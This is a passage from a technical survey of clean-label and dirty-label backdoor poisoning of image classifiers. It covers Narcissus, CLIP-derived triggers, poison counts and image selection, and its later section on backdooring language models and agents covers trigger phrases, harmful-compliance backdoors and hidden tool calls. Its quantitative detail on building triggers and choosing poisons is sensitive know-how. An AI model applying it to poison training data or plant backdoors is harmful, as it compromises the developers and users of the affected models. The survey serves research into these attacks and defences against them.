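where $f_P$ is the proxy and $D_k$ contains the attacker's images of the target class $k$. The only change from the objective for a targeted UAP is the choice of images. A targeted UAP pushes frogs toward "bird", while this trigger makes the proxy more certain that birds are birds. Zeng and colleagues describe it as pointing toward the inside of the class.

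For the two-class linear classifier, both objectives have the same solution. The trigger adds $w^\top\delta$ to every score, so the pattern that moves birds furthest into their own class also moves frogs furthest toward it. In a deep network, the local weights near a bird differ from those near a frog, so one pattern may not achieve both objectives. Zeng and colleagues argue that the inward direction depends mainly on where the target-class images lie and less on the boundaries with other classes. If they are right, an attacker can still find that direction with a proxy that learned different classes and therefore has different boundaries.

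The attacker builds the proxy in two stages, first training it on the public images and then continuing for a few passes over the target-class images alone. Training on both sets together worked about as well, but an attacker would then have to retrain the whole proxy for every new target class. Zeng and colleagues tried different amounts of the second stage with CIFAR-10 as the victim's data, 25 poisons, and a proxy that had first learned from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes:

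| Passes over the target-class images | ASR, 150 trigger updates | ASR, 1,000 trigger updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.63% | 85.88% |
| 1 | 90.60% | 90.61% |
| 5 | 77.17% | 97.36% |
| 10 | 79.37% | 85.74% |
| 15 | 90.51% | 83.80% |

In the first row, the proxy was trained only on public images, and the target-class images were used only to compute the trigger. The attack still reached an ASR of 85.88%, so much of its success doesn't depend on training the proxy on the victim's target-class data.

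More passes did not always help. Zeng and colleagues explain that a proxy trained too much in this way already fits the target-class images so well that the trigger has little left to improve. This is the shrinking factor $1-p$ again, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to the label. Another possible reason is that a proxy trained only on birds at this stage can lower its loss by classifying every image as a bird, which would blur the features the trigger is supposed to exploit.

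The rows rank differently in the two columns, but each figure is an average of three runs, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Zeng and colleagues used the best combination as their default, and the 97.36% it gave is also their main result for CIFAR-10. A real attacker could not use the victim's test results to choose the settings.

### Three pairs of datasets

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, training the proxy on a different public dataset each time. The proxy and the victim were both ResNet-18s, and the perturbation budget for the poisons was 16/255. The table includes only earlier attacks designed, like Narcissus, to redirect images from every class.

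| Victim's data | Proxy's public data | Poisons | ASR, Narcissus | Best earlier clean-label ASR | Best dirty-label ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 | 97.36% | 3.21% | 88.12% |
| PubFig (faces) | CelebA (faces) | 3 | 99.89% | 1.55% | 30.17% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Caltech-256 | 50 | 85.81% | 1.72% | 0.47% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the attacker poisoned 0.05% of the 100,000 training images and reached an ASR of 85.81%, compared with 1.72% for the best earlier clean-label attack. Any of those earlier attacks that used a proxy trained it on the victim's own data. However, the 50 poisoned images were a tenth of the target class, since each class has only 500 training images.

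The earlier attacks also did badly because they used so few poisons. According to Zeng and colleagues, most previous studies had poisoned between 5% and 20% of the data. When they poisoned 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10, the older clean-label attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the victim's accuracy on clean images of that class fell from about 94% to about 85%. A victim who checks each class separately would notice the drop.

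Zeng and colleagues state that the victim's classes and the proxy's public classes never overlap, but this seems truer of the labels than of what the images show. Tiny-ImageNet has a bullfrog class, which was the target in the third experiment, and CIFAR-10 has a frog class. Unless Zeng and colleagues removed such classes, the proxy for CIFAR-10 was trained on many images of frogs, labeled as bullfrogs. The face datasets are more clearly separate, because each person is a different class, but both consist of celebrity portraits.

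*Narcissus* also reports an ASR for a clean model, 0.44% on CIFAR-10 and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet. These rates are so close to what one would expect without the trigger that they may have been measured without it. The clean CIFAR-10 model misclassified 4.41% of its test images, which is 0.49% per class if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The same calculation gives 0.18% for Tiny-ImageNet. If the clean model was tested only on ordinary images, these rates don't show how well the trigger works without poisoning, and a trigger that pushes images into a class on the proxy could well have some effect on a clean victim.

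### A larger trigger at test time

Narcissus changes pixel values by at most 16/255 in the poisoned training images, but triples the trigger in the test images, where the change can reach 48/255. Zeng and colleagues justify this on the grounds that people inspect test images less carefully than training images, and that the patches in several earlier attacks change pixels by up to 255/255. But those patches cover only a small part of the image, while the Narcissus trigger covers all of it.

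In the toy model with birds and frogs, a trigger that is new to the victim needs a weight above 2.94 to turn a frog into a "bird". If the attacker triples the trigger at test time, a weight of 0.98 is enough. The amount of training needed then falls from 345 to 33 for clean-label poisons, or to about a tenth, but only from 3.9 to 1.1 for mislabelled poisons. Enlarging the trigger therefore helps most in the setting where clean-label attacks struggle, because the attacker can skip the late part of training, when the victim learns almost nothing more from each poison.

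Lederer and colleagues objected that the enlarged trigger is relatively easy to see. In *Silent Killer*, they retested their own implementation of Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16/255 at both training and test time. With 500 poisons, the ASR was 59.06% on ResNet-18, 85.00% on MobileNetV2 and 77.56% on VGG11. They used 20 times as many poisons as Zeng and colleagues, but their ASR on ResNet-18 was 38 percentage points lower.

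The smaller test trigger probably accounts for much of that drop, but Lederer and colleagues also counted only test images from one source class for each target, and their victim models were less accurate on clean images. Huynh and colleagues likewise got an ASR of only 47.86% when they ran Narcissus with 25 poisons. The 97.36% is therefore better read as what the attack can do with well-chosen settings and an enlarged trigger than as its typical performance.

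Even so, these success rates are all far above those of the earlier clean-label attacks at similar poisoning rates. The proxy's architecture does not seem critical either. Zeng and colleagues tried nine pairings of three architectures, and the ASR stayed above 82% for all of them.

### CLIP as a ready-made proxy

Li and colleagues use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training) as their proxy instead of training one. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for texts, and the training brought the vectors of matching images and texts close together.

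This makes CLIP a classifier for any list of classes that somebody can name. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and computes its text vector. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose prompt has the most similar vector, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. Li and colleagues turn these similarities into scores that add up to 1:

$$f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x)_i = \frac{\cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(p_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(p_j)\big)}$$

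Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the image and text encoders, $p_i$ is the prompt for class $i$, and $C$ is the number of classes.

These scores can be very even. Suppose a photograph of a frog has a cosine of 0.30 with the frog prompt and 0.20 with each of the other nine CIFAR-10 prompts. The score for "frog" is 0.30/2.10, or 14%, and every other class gets 9.5%. The attacker can still use such even scores, because the signed step uses only the sign of each gradient component. With a cross-entropy loss, even scores also keep every image contributing to the sum, because no image gets a "bird" score close to 100%.

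**CLIP-UAP** puts these scores into the usual objective for a targeted UAP, with $f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ as the model. The attacker solves it with signed steps and a budget of 8/255. CLIP-UAP still uses a proxy model, but the proxy is CLIP, which somebody else has already trained on other data. The attacker no longer needs the victim's complete training set, but the objective still sums over $D'$, the images the attacker can get, even though Li and colleagues call their triggers independent of the training data.

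The attacker needs a list of the victim's class names to write the prompts, and Li and colleagues assume this list is public. In the face-recognition example it would not be, so an attacker would have to guess the other class names to use CLIP-UAP, but could still use Narcissus.

**CLIP-CFA**, for "contrastive feature augmentation", needs neither class names nor a target class. It uses only the image encoder and two different photographs, $x$ and $x_1$, at a time:

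$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = -\,\frac{\cos\big(E_I(x+\delta),\,E_I(x_1+\delta)\big)}{\cos\big(E_I(x+\delta),\,E_I(x)\big)}$$

The loss falls when the trigger raises the CLIP similarity between two unrelated photographs, and when it lowers the similarity between each photograph and its own original. Without a trigger, each photograph is identical to its original, so the denominator is 1 and the loss is the negative of the similarity between the two photographs, for example −0.6. If the trigger raises that similarity to 0.9 and lowers the similarity with the original to 0.5, the loss falls to −1.8.

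The resulting pattern dominates the features CLIP extracts from an image but does not push the image toward any particular class. It is input-agnostic and computed on a proxy, but it is not a targeted UAP, so the attacker can reuse it for any target class. A victim model would have to learn the link between the trigger and the target class almost entirely from the poisoning.

**CLIP-CFE**, for "clean feature erasing", does not produce a trigger at all. It computes a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image to be poisoned:

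$$\delta_i = \underset{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\min} \; \left\| f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x_i+\delta_i) - \left(\tfrac{1}{C},\dots,\tfrac{1}{C}\right) \right\|^2$$

After 50 signed steps, the image should have about the same CLIP similarity to every prompt. The attacker can then add any trigger, including a plain patch. Zhao and colleagues had also aimed for equal probabilities for video, but they needed a proxy trained on the victim's videos.

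### How the CLIP triggers performed

Li and colleagues poisoned 750 CIFAR-100 images (1.5% of the training set) from all classes, changed their labels to the target class and trained a VGG-16 victim. The ASR was 87.8% for BadNets, 82.5% for Blended, 98.4% for CLIP-UAP and 98.8% for CLIP-CFA. The victim's benign accuracy stayed at about 70% with every trigger. Using other versions of CLIP made little difference.

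CLIP-CFA did as well as CLIP-UAP, even though it isn't designed to push images toward a particular class. So in this setting, a trigger can work well without exploiting an existing tendency toward the target class. But these were dirty-label attacks with hundreds of poisons, so conditions were fairly easy for all four triggers.

The comparison also omits the most informative trigger for this question, a UAP computed on a proxy trained on the victim's full training set. Li and colleagues excluded such attacks because the attacker they assumed could not carry them out. We therefore know that CLIP triggers beat a small patch and a faint picture, but not how much an attacker loses by using CLIP instead of that proxy. The comparison also lacks a clean-trained victim, so we can't tell how much of CLIP-UAP's 98.4% came from the poisons.

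Results with correct labels were much worse, and Li and colleagues call them poor. Erasing the clean features raised the ASR by 187% for BadNets, 150% for Blended, 110% for CLIP-UAP and 229% for CLIP-CFA on the same dataset and architecture. These are relative gains from a low starting point. For example, a gain of 229% would turn an ASR of 10% into 33%. Allowing perturbations of up to 16/255 improved the results by more than 500%, but made the changes more visible. The attacker could not add more poisons because they had already used the whole target class.

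### Aerial photographs, flowers and transformers

CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures on the web, so Li and colleagues tested less familiar images using UCM, a collection of aerial photographs in 21 classes such as harbours, runways and golf courses. They trained VGG-16 victims on 1,050 images, poisoned 5% of them with changed labels and made "agricultural" the target class. As proxies, they tried both the general CLIP and a version that other developers had fine-tuned on satellite and aerial images.

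| Trigger | Poisoned images from | General CLIP, 8/255 | General CLIP, 16/255 | Satellite CLIP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | All classes | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| CLIP-UAP | All classes | 86.0% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| CLIP-CFA | All classes | 89.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| BadNets | One class | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| CLIP-UAP | One class | 72.2% | 78.3% | 82.3% |
| CLIP-CFA | One class | 58.5% | 71.3% | 73.5% |

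(BadNets has the same figure in each column because it uses no proxy.)

With poisoned images from all classes, the general CLIP lost the advantage it had on CIFAR-100, and both of its triggers did worse than a simple patch. Using the satellite version of CLIP instead raised the ASR of CLIP-UAP by 5.7 points with images from all classes and by 10.1 points with images from one class. Both gains were larger than those from doubling the budget, so for unusual images, a better-matched proxy helped the attacker more than a stronger trigger.

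Li and colleagues do not say whether the satellite model was trained on any of the UCM photographs. It may have been, since UCM is a public collection, and the "other data" would then include some of the victim's data.

Erasing the clean features with the satellite model raised the ASR of BadNets further, from 91.6% to 95.2% with all classes and from 69.2% to 83.7% with one class. These poisons had the wrong labels, so the logistic model predicted that erasing would lower the ASR. The increase supports Li and colleagues' view that clean features and trigger features become entangled. Erasing with the general CLIP at the same budget hardly changed the ASR with all classes and lowered it to 66.1% with one class. Noise computed on a poorly matched model may fail to erase the features the victim model uses.

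Classes that differ only in fine detail were less of a problem for the CLIP triggers than aerial views. On Oxford-Flowers, which contains 102 kinds of flower, Li and colleagues poisoned 307 of 6,140 training images, and both CLIP triggers beat BadNets and Blended without lowering benign accuracy. The victims in their main experiments were convolutional networks, but the same was true for a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images.

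### General models in work from 2026

Newer work also uses pretrained general models, though not always as stand-ins for a classifier. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) considers victims who add artificial images to their training sets. Its attack, InvLBA, inserts the trigger in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The latent space contains the compressed version of an image that the generator works on before turning it into pixels. With Stable Diffusion, as with CLIP, the attacker doesn't have to train a large model on the victim's data.

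In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker supplies the general model by publishing an image encoder with a dormant backdoor, which becomes active only after the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The attacker has no access to that data but still needs a small, similar dataset to compute the trigger. They must therefore predict the kind of task and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect one.

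*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) relaxes that requirement for the images used to compute a trigger, not those used to train the model. A defender who has a suspicious version of CLIP looks for a small perturbation toward each class, which requires about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the task. But the defender has the actual model, while a poisoner has to train a proxy for it, and unrelated images might be useless for that training even if they work for computing the trigger.

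Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derived a trigger from general assumptions about natural images, without a proxy or any training images. They report an ASR of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 clean-label poisons and a budget of 10/255. The attacker still needs target-class images to poison, but doesn't need similar data to make the trigger. A proxy is therefore worth using only if it offers some advantage over this kind of trigger.

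### How similar the data must be

The proxy's training data should probably contain the same broad kind of image as the victim's, but need not include the same photographs or classes. In the *Narcissus* experiments, Zeng and colleagues used proxies trained on faces to attack a model for faces, and proxies trained on everyday objects and animals to attack models for those. They did not test a mismatched pair, such as a proxy trained on faces and a victim that classifies animals, so their results do not show how different the two datasets can be before the attack begins to fail.

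CLIP's 400 million training pictures came from the web and must include a great many of the animals, vehicles and plants that make up CIFAR-100. The data were broader than the victim's but probably covered much of the same subject matter, so the CLIP results on CIFAR-100 are weak evidence that a proxy can be trained on quite different data. The drop on aerial photographs, which are rarer on the web, fits this reading.

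Variety may matter as much as similarity, at least for the images that the attacker poisons. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared an attacker who had only ImageNet photographs with one who had CIFAR-10 images from a single class. Both changed the labels and poisoned 2% of the training set. The attacker with the ImageNet photographs had the higher ASR throughout, which Li and colleagues attributed to the diversity of the poisoned images. CLIP-UAP and CLIP-CFA also use these images to compute the trigger, so for those triggers the experiment does not separate the images' effect on the trigger from their effect as poisoned samples.

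None of these studies gradually varies how similar the proxy's data is to the victim's while keeping everything else fixed. The three dataset pairs in *Narcissus* also differ in image size, number of classes and number of poisons. When Liao and colleagues withheld the victim's traffic signs from the proxy, they also trained it on only a tenth as many images. The satellite experiment comes closest, because it changes the proxy's training but keeps the victim, the budget and the number of poisons the same. However, it compares only two proxies.

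A proper test would use a series of proxies with the same architecture and number of training images, each with more of the victim's images replaced by images from elsewhere. It would also measure how well each trigger works on a clean victim, because training the proxy on data closer to the victim's could raise the ASR by making the trigger easier to learn, or only by making it work better without any poisoning.

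## How many poisoned images are needed

*Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for attackers to poison fewer images. An attacker who needs to alter less of the training data can attack more victims, and a victim who inspects the data is less likely to notice the attack. Published attacks on CIFAR-10 use from 20 to several thousand poisoned images.

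### Why success rises and then levels off

The toy model with birds and frogs gives a curve of the right shape. Suppose the victim makes $E$ passes over the training data, so that each of the $P$ poisons raises the trigger's weight $b$ once per pass. The earlier formula for the amount of training then becomes

$$\eta P E = b + e^{s_0}\left(e^{b}-1\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $s_0$ is a poison's score before the model has learned the trigger. While $b$ is small, it grows almost in proportion to $P$. Once $b$ is large, the exponential term dominates, and doubling the number of poisons adds little more than 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to $b$.

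Frogs also differ in how easily the trigger can turn them into "birds". Suppose their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2.94 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 100 mislabelled frogs are just enough to bring $b$ to 2.94. Treating every poison as an average frog gives these values:

| Poisons | Trigger weight $b$ | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.90 | 2% |
| 50 | 1.71 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.94 | 50% |
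| 200 | 4.22 | 90% |
| 400 | 5.27 | 99% |
| 800 | 6.16 | 99.9% |

The choice of 100 is arbitrary, but the curve flattens because the model already fits the later poisons and learns little from them, and because few frog images are left to convert.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows the upper part of such a curve for the Blended trigger with changed labels, on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. When the poisoned images were chosen at random, increasing their number from 500 to 750 raised the ASR from 87.6% to 93.2%. Increasing it from 1,500 to 1,750 raised the ASR only from 96.3% to 97.0%.

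A flat curve can also mean the attack isn't working. When Nguyen and colleagues put a BadNets patch on correctly labelled traffic signs, poisoning 5% of the target class gave an ASR of 5.72%, and poisoning 20% gave 6.13%. On CIFAR-10, the same increase raised the ASR from 30.81% to 78.28%.

ASR rises steeply at different poisoning rates for different tasks. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked an object detector using a spatial arrangement as the trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead, and its ASR stopped rising at a poisoning rate of about 0.9%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested image triggers on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The triggers that did badly at 1% all reached a high ASR at about 5%.

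Poisoning too many images can also harm a clean-label attack. Zhao and colleagues' video attack collapsed when every clip of the target class carried the patch. Turner and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the model relies so completely on the trigger that it no longer recognises the target class without it. The attacker might then have a high ASR, but the victim would see benign accuracy drop.

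### Three triggers with fewer and fewer poisons

Li and colleagues compared how well BadNets, Blended and a UAP trigger work with fewer poisoned images. They trained VGG-16 victims on CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, always with the same target class, and averaged five runs. All three triggers had a lower ASR when there were fewer poisoned images. Blended's ASR dropped the most, while the UAP still did relatively well at low poisoning rates.

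Their explanation is that the attacker computed the UAP on a proxy trained on the victim's entire training set. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the proxy's training data never vary. The three triggers also differ in shape and strength, which could make one easier to learn than another.

A UAP may also hold up better because it works to some extent without poisons. Let $g(n)$ be the share of the remaining test images that $n$ poisons convert, so that

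$$\mathrm{ASR}(n) = \mathrm{ASR}(0) + \big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(0)\big)\,g(n)$$

Suppose halving the number of poisons cuts $g$ from 80% to 40% for every trigger. The ASR of a patch with no effect on a clean model falls from 80% to 40%. The ASR of a UAP that already fools a clean model on half of all images falls only from 90% to 70%, even though the victim has learned both backdoors equally well. For this reason, Lederer and colleagues plotted the success rate without poisoning next to their curve, but Li and colleagues do not report this rate for theirs.

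Li and colleagues later varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, and both CLIP triggers beat BadNets and Blended. These results suggest that access to the full training set isn't essential. A computed trigger can have an advantage even when the proxy learned from other data, although a proxy trained on the victim's images might increase that advantage.

### Twenty images out of 50,000

The lowest count comes from Xia and colleagues' *Efficient Trojan Injection* (2023), which argues for strengthening an existing flaw instead of implanting a new one. It reports an average ASR of 92.1% with 20 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, and 90.4% with 30 among CIFAR-100's 50,000. The two experiments covered 240 victim models, so a few lucky training runs cannot explain the result.

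By comparison, the randomly chosen Blended poisons above had an ASR of 87.6% with 500 images, 25 times as many. But the two averages do not show how much of this reduction comes from the trigger and how much from the choice of images. A baseline is also needed, since some of the 92.1% might occur even without the 20 images. Li and colleagues cite *Efficient Trojan Injection* only as a page on OpenReview, which hosts submitted papers and their reviews, so the citation does not show that the paper passed peer review.

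A few dozen images can also be enough with clean labels, as Narcissus showed on Tiny-ImageNet with 0.05% of the training set. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tried 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 poisons per target class. With 75, the version of their attack that weakens the clean features with adversarial perturbations had an ASR above 50% for half of the ten classes. They used a fully visible patch, and the victims trained without data augmentation (random changes such as cropping or flipping the training images). Both conditions help the attacker.

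Other clean-label attacks need far more poisoned images. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two of them reached ASRs of only 48.18% and 1.78% when a tenth of the target class was poisoned. The experimenters had to poison half the class to make the attacks strong enough to test a defence.

The strength of the trigger matters as much as the number of poisoned images. In the toy model, if the victim responds half as strongly to the trigger, the attacker needs about four times as many poisons at the start of training. *RPP* (2026) reports an ASR above 95% with only 0.3% of the data poisoned, on training sets with very unequal class sizes. With smaller triggers at the same poisoning rate, none of the attacks tested kept a high ASR. A low poison count is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the trigger, both in training and at test time.

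### Choosing which images to poison

Attackers can also use fewer poisoned images by choosing them carefully, whatever trigger they use. Xia and colleagues were among the first to study this for backdoors. They began by counting "forgetting events", in which the victim model assigns a poisoned image to the target class at one point in training but not at the next. Of 2,500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 66.1% had no forgetting events, 17.0% had one and the rest had at least two.

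Xia and colleagues then removed poisons and retrained the model. Removing them at random reduced the ASR from the start. Removing the least forgotten ones first barely changed the ASR until 40% were gone, so about 1,000 of the 2,500 poisons had contributed very little. The ASR began to fall as they removed more, and fell quickly beyond 60%.

An attacker can't simply poison a very large set once and keep the images that the model forgets most often. When Xia and colleagues added more poisoned images, the number forgotten more than once stayed about the same. They think the trigger is too easy to learn when it appears in many examples, which hides the differences between images. In the toy model, too, more poisoned images make $b$ grow faster, and the model soon fits all of them.

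Their solution, the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS), therefore works with a small pool of poisons and repeats the following steps:

1. Train a model from scratch on the clean data and the current pool, counting how often it forgets each poison.
2. Discard a fixed share of the pool, starting with the poisons it forgot least.
3. Refill the pool with random images that carry the trigger.

Each round is a proxy attack, a complete trial run of poisoning and training. This is different from a proxy model, which is used to make some triggers. FUS can select images for triggers that need no proxy model, such as Blended, which Xia and colleagues used. The usual setting was ten rounds of 60 passes over the data, so choosing one set of images took 600 passes.

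The table compares discarding half the pool in each round with discarding all of it. An attacker who discards everything ends up with a random set, so the middle row can serve as a baseline.

| Poisons | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 1,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, whole pool replaced | 87.6% | 93.2% | 94.1% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| ASR, half the pool replaced | 92.1% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.1% |

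Xia and colleagues say that FUS reaches the same ASR as random selection with 47% to 75% of the poisons. The table is consistent with this: random selection needs 1,750 poisons to reach 97.0%, while FUS needs about 840 (48%) by linear interpolation. But at 1,750 poisons, the ASR of FUS is only 2.1 percentage points higher. The curve is flat there, so a small gain in ASR takes many more poisons, and the advantage of FUS looks larger when measured in poisons than in ASR.

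The main comparison gave FUS and random selection the same computing time, enough for 3 runs of FUS or 30 random sets, and used the best result from each. This is fair to random selection, but an attacker can only pick the best of 30 random sets by training a model on each. An attacker who draws a single random set would usually do worse.

The selected images also worked on victim models with other architectures, optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates. In these settings, FUS reduced the number of poisoned images needed by 14% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and by 9% to 49% on a set of ten ImageNet classes. However, the attacker still needs the victim's complete training set to run the proxy attacks, and Li and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both reject the assumption of such access as unrealistic.

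*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that images selected by FUS worked far better as poisons than random images with the same mix of classes. Those random images did about as well as random images spread evenly over the classes, so the mix of classes doesn't seem to explain the advantage of FUS. The selected images also depended to some extent on the trigger. An image that makes an efficient poison with one trigger may be a poor choice with another, so an attacker who switches from Blended to a UAP should probably run the selection again.

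Later methods need much less computation. Wu and colleagues score each poison by the model's confidence instead of counting forgetting events, and search greedily for the best set. They report that this matches or beats the forgetting score on images and 3D point clouds, and takes only a few more passes than a normal training run.

An attacker can also select images without a proxy attack. The Proxy attack-Free Strategy favours images that remain similar to their triggered versions, while keeping the chosen set diverse. These images may work well because the trigger barely shows in them, so the victim model has to learn to recognise even a weak trigger. "Proxy attack-free" describes only how the attacker selects the images. The trigger may still be a UAP computed on a proxy model, and comparing the images requires a pretrained network to extract their features.

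One argument for this approach is that it saves computing time. A weaker one is that a proxy attack may pick the wrong images if its settings differ from the victim's. Xia and colleagues' results on other architectures and optimisers suggest that this isn't a serious problem, at least for Blended on CIFAR-10.

### Selecting from one class

Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies only the images of the target class and cannot see any others. Their score for hard images is the average distance between the pretrained features of an image $x$ and those of its $k$ nearest neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_k$ in the class:

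$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

Here $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and $k$ is 50. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are the least typical of the class. This score correlated at only 0.50 with a measure of difficulty that requires a model trained on all the victim's classes, but the images it selected were still useful.

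The next table shows how much this can reduce the number of poisoned images needed on CIFAR-10. SIG is the trigger made of faint stripes, and the pretrained network was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

| Victim and trigger | 250 random poisons | 1,000 random poisons | 250 atypical poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNets | 30.81% | 78.28% | 90.01% |
| ResNet-18, Blended | 28.94% | 44.26% | 47.68% |
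| ResNet-18, SIG | 50.28% | 78.45% | 81.65% |
| VGG19, BadNets | 63.24% | 79.55% | 83.43% |
| VGG19, Blended | 17.32% | 34.36% | 22.86% |
| VGG19, SIG | 22.28% | 67.57% | 47.89% |

On ResNet-18, 250 atypical images worked better than 1,000 random ones with every trigger. On VGG19, this held only for BadNets, though atypical images always worked better than the same number of random ones. The reduction in poisoned images is larger than FUS achieved with changed labels. We would expect this from the toy model, in which mislabelled frogs are already hard examples.

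Nguyen and colleagues also tried training a model to distinguish the target class from unrelated Tiny-ImageNet photographs and then poisoning the target-class images with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, this usually did worse than using the pretrained network, even though it takes more data and computing.

Image selection can be combined with trigger design, as the Narcissus results with 25 poisoned images showed. But Xia and colleagues selected images for Blended, and Nguyen and colleagues selected them for BadNets, Blended, SIG and Narcissus. Neither study measured how much selection would improve an attack that uses an ordinary targeted UAP.

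### A share of the data or a number of images

None of the curves above shows whether the attacker needs a certain number of poisons or a certain share of the training set. CIFAR-10 always has 50,000 training images, so doubling the number of poisons also roughly doubles their share.

In the toy model, the number of poisoned images matters, rather than their share of the training set. Clean images leave the trigger's weight unchanged, so adding a million of them does not undo the poisons' effect. This assumes that the victim makes the same number of passes over the larger set. If the victim keeps the number of training steps fixed, the model trains on each poison less often, and the share does matter.

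Weight decay also makes the share matter. It is a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If its strength is $\gamma$, the trigger's weight stops growing when the average push from the poisons balances the shrinkage:

$$\frac{P}{N}\,(1-p) = \gamma\, b$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $P/N$ is the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both set $\gamma$ to 0.0005. With that value and mislabelled frogs, $b$ settles at 4.25 at a poisoning rate of 1%, which is enough for an average frog to be classified as a bird. At 0.1%, $b$ settles at 1.59, which is too low regardless of how many images make up that 0.1%.

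A real training run usually stops well before reaching this balance. With Li and colleagues' settings, a weight that received no push would shrink by only about 30% over the 70 passes. Their victim models should therefore fall between the two cases, with the number of poisons mattering most and the share having some effect.

The best evidence comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, as is standard, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after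 the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisons from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR depended mainly on how many poisons the model had been trained on, but more were needed when they were packed densely into the same batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so 50 poisons in one step would have less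 effect than 50 spread over many.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisons needed. However, further training on only clean data can weaken a backdoor. The German backdoor slowly faded over at least 1,700 additional steps. This fits the idea that a model can gradually lose a behaviour it is no longer trained on, even though clean examples do not directly oppose the trigger.

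*SilentCall* (2026) examined the same question for backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden calls to software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when the 750 made up 49% of the data. Most successes began at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, much less than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but both studies found that a larger clean dataset gives little protection.

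They differ on the number itself, as expected, because the attacks were different. The 250 documents taught a model to produce gibberish during pretraining, and the 1,000 examples taught a different model a specific action during fine-tuning. "Near-constant" means that the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data, not that 250 poisons are enough for any backdoor.

Souly and colleagues used fixed phrases as triggers and no proxy model, so their results don't show how well UAPs work. An experimenter could test UAPs in a similar way, by poisoning 100 images with one and training victims on sets of increasing size, from 5,000 images to a million. An attacker who trains the proxy on the victim's whole dataset gets a better proxy as that dataset grows, so if the ASR stayed constant, the improved trigger might be offsetting the effect of dilution. The experiment would therefore need a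 second series in which the proxy and trigger stay the same.

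## Comparison with triggers made without a proxy model

Souly and colleagues used fixed phrases as triggers, and *BadNets* used a bright pixel. Neither required any computation, so a proxy model is worth using only if the trigger computed with it works better than a pattern the attacker could simply have picked. Many papers report that it does, but in most of their comparisons the two triggers also differ in other ways.

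### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison puts both triggers on the same images, because choosing harder images can by itself double the attack success rate of a BadNets patch. It also uses the same victim model and changes the labels for both triggers or for neither. A patch uses no knowledge of the victim, so the computed trigger should come from a proxy that the attacker could really have trained. The comparison should also test both triggers on a clean victim model.

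Size is harder to equalise, because a patch changes a few pixels a lot while a UAP changes all of them a little. The linear victim from earlier suggests a common measure. One training step raises a trigger's score shift by $\eta(1-p)\|\delta\|_2^2$, so at a given $p$ the victim learns two triggers at the same rate if their squared pixel changes have the same sum. A 2×2 patch on a CIFAR image covers 12 of the 3,072 pixel values. If it changes each of them by 128 levels, then

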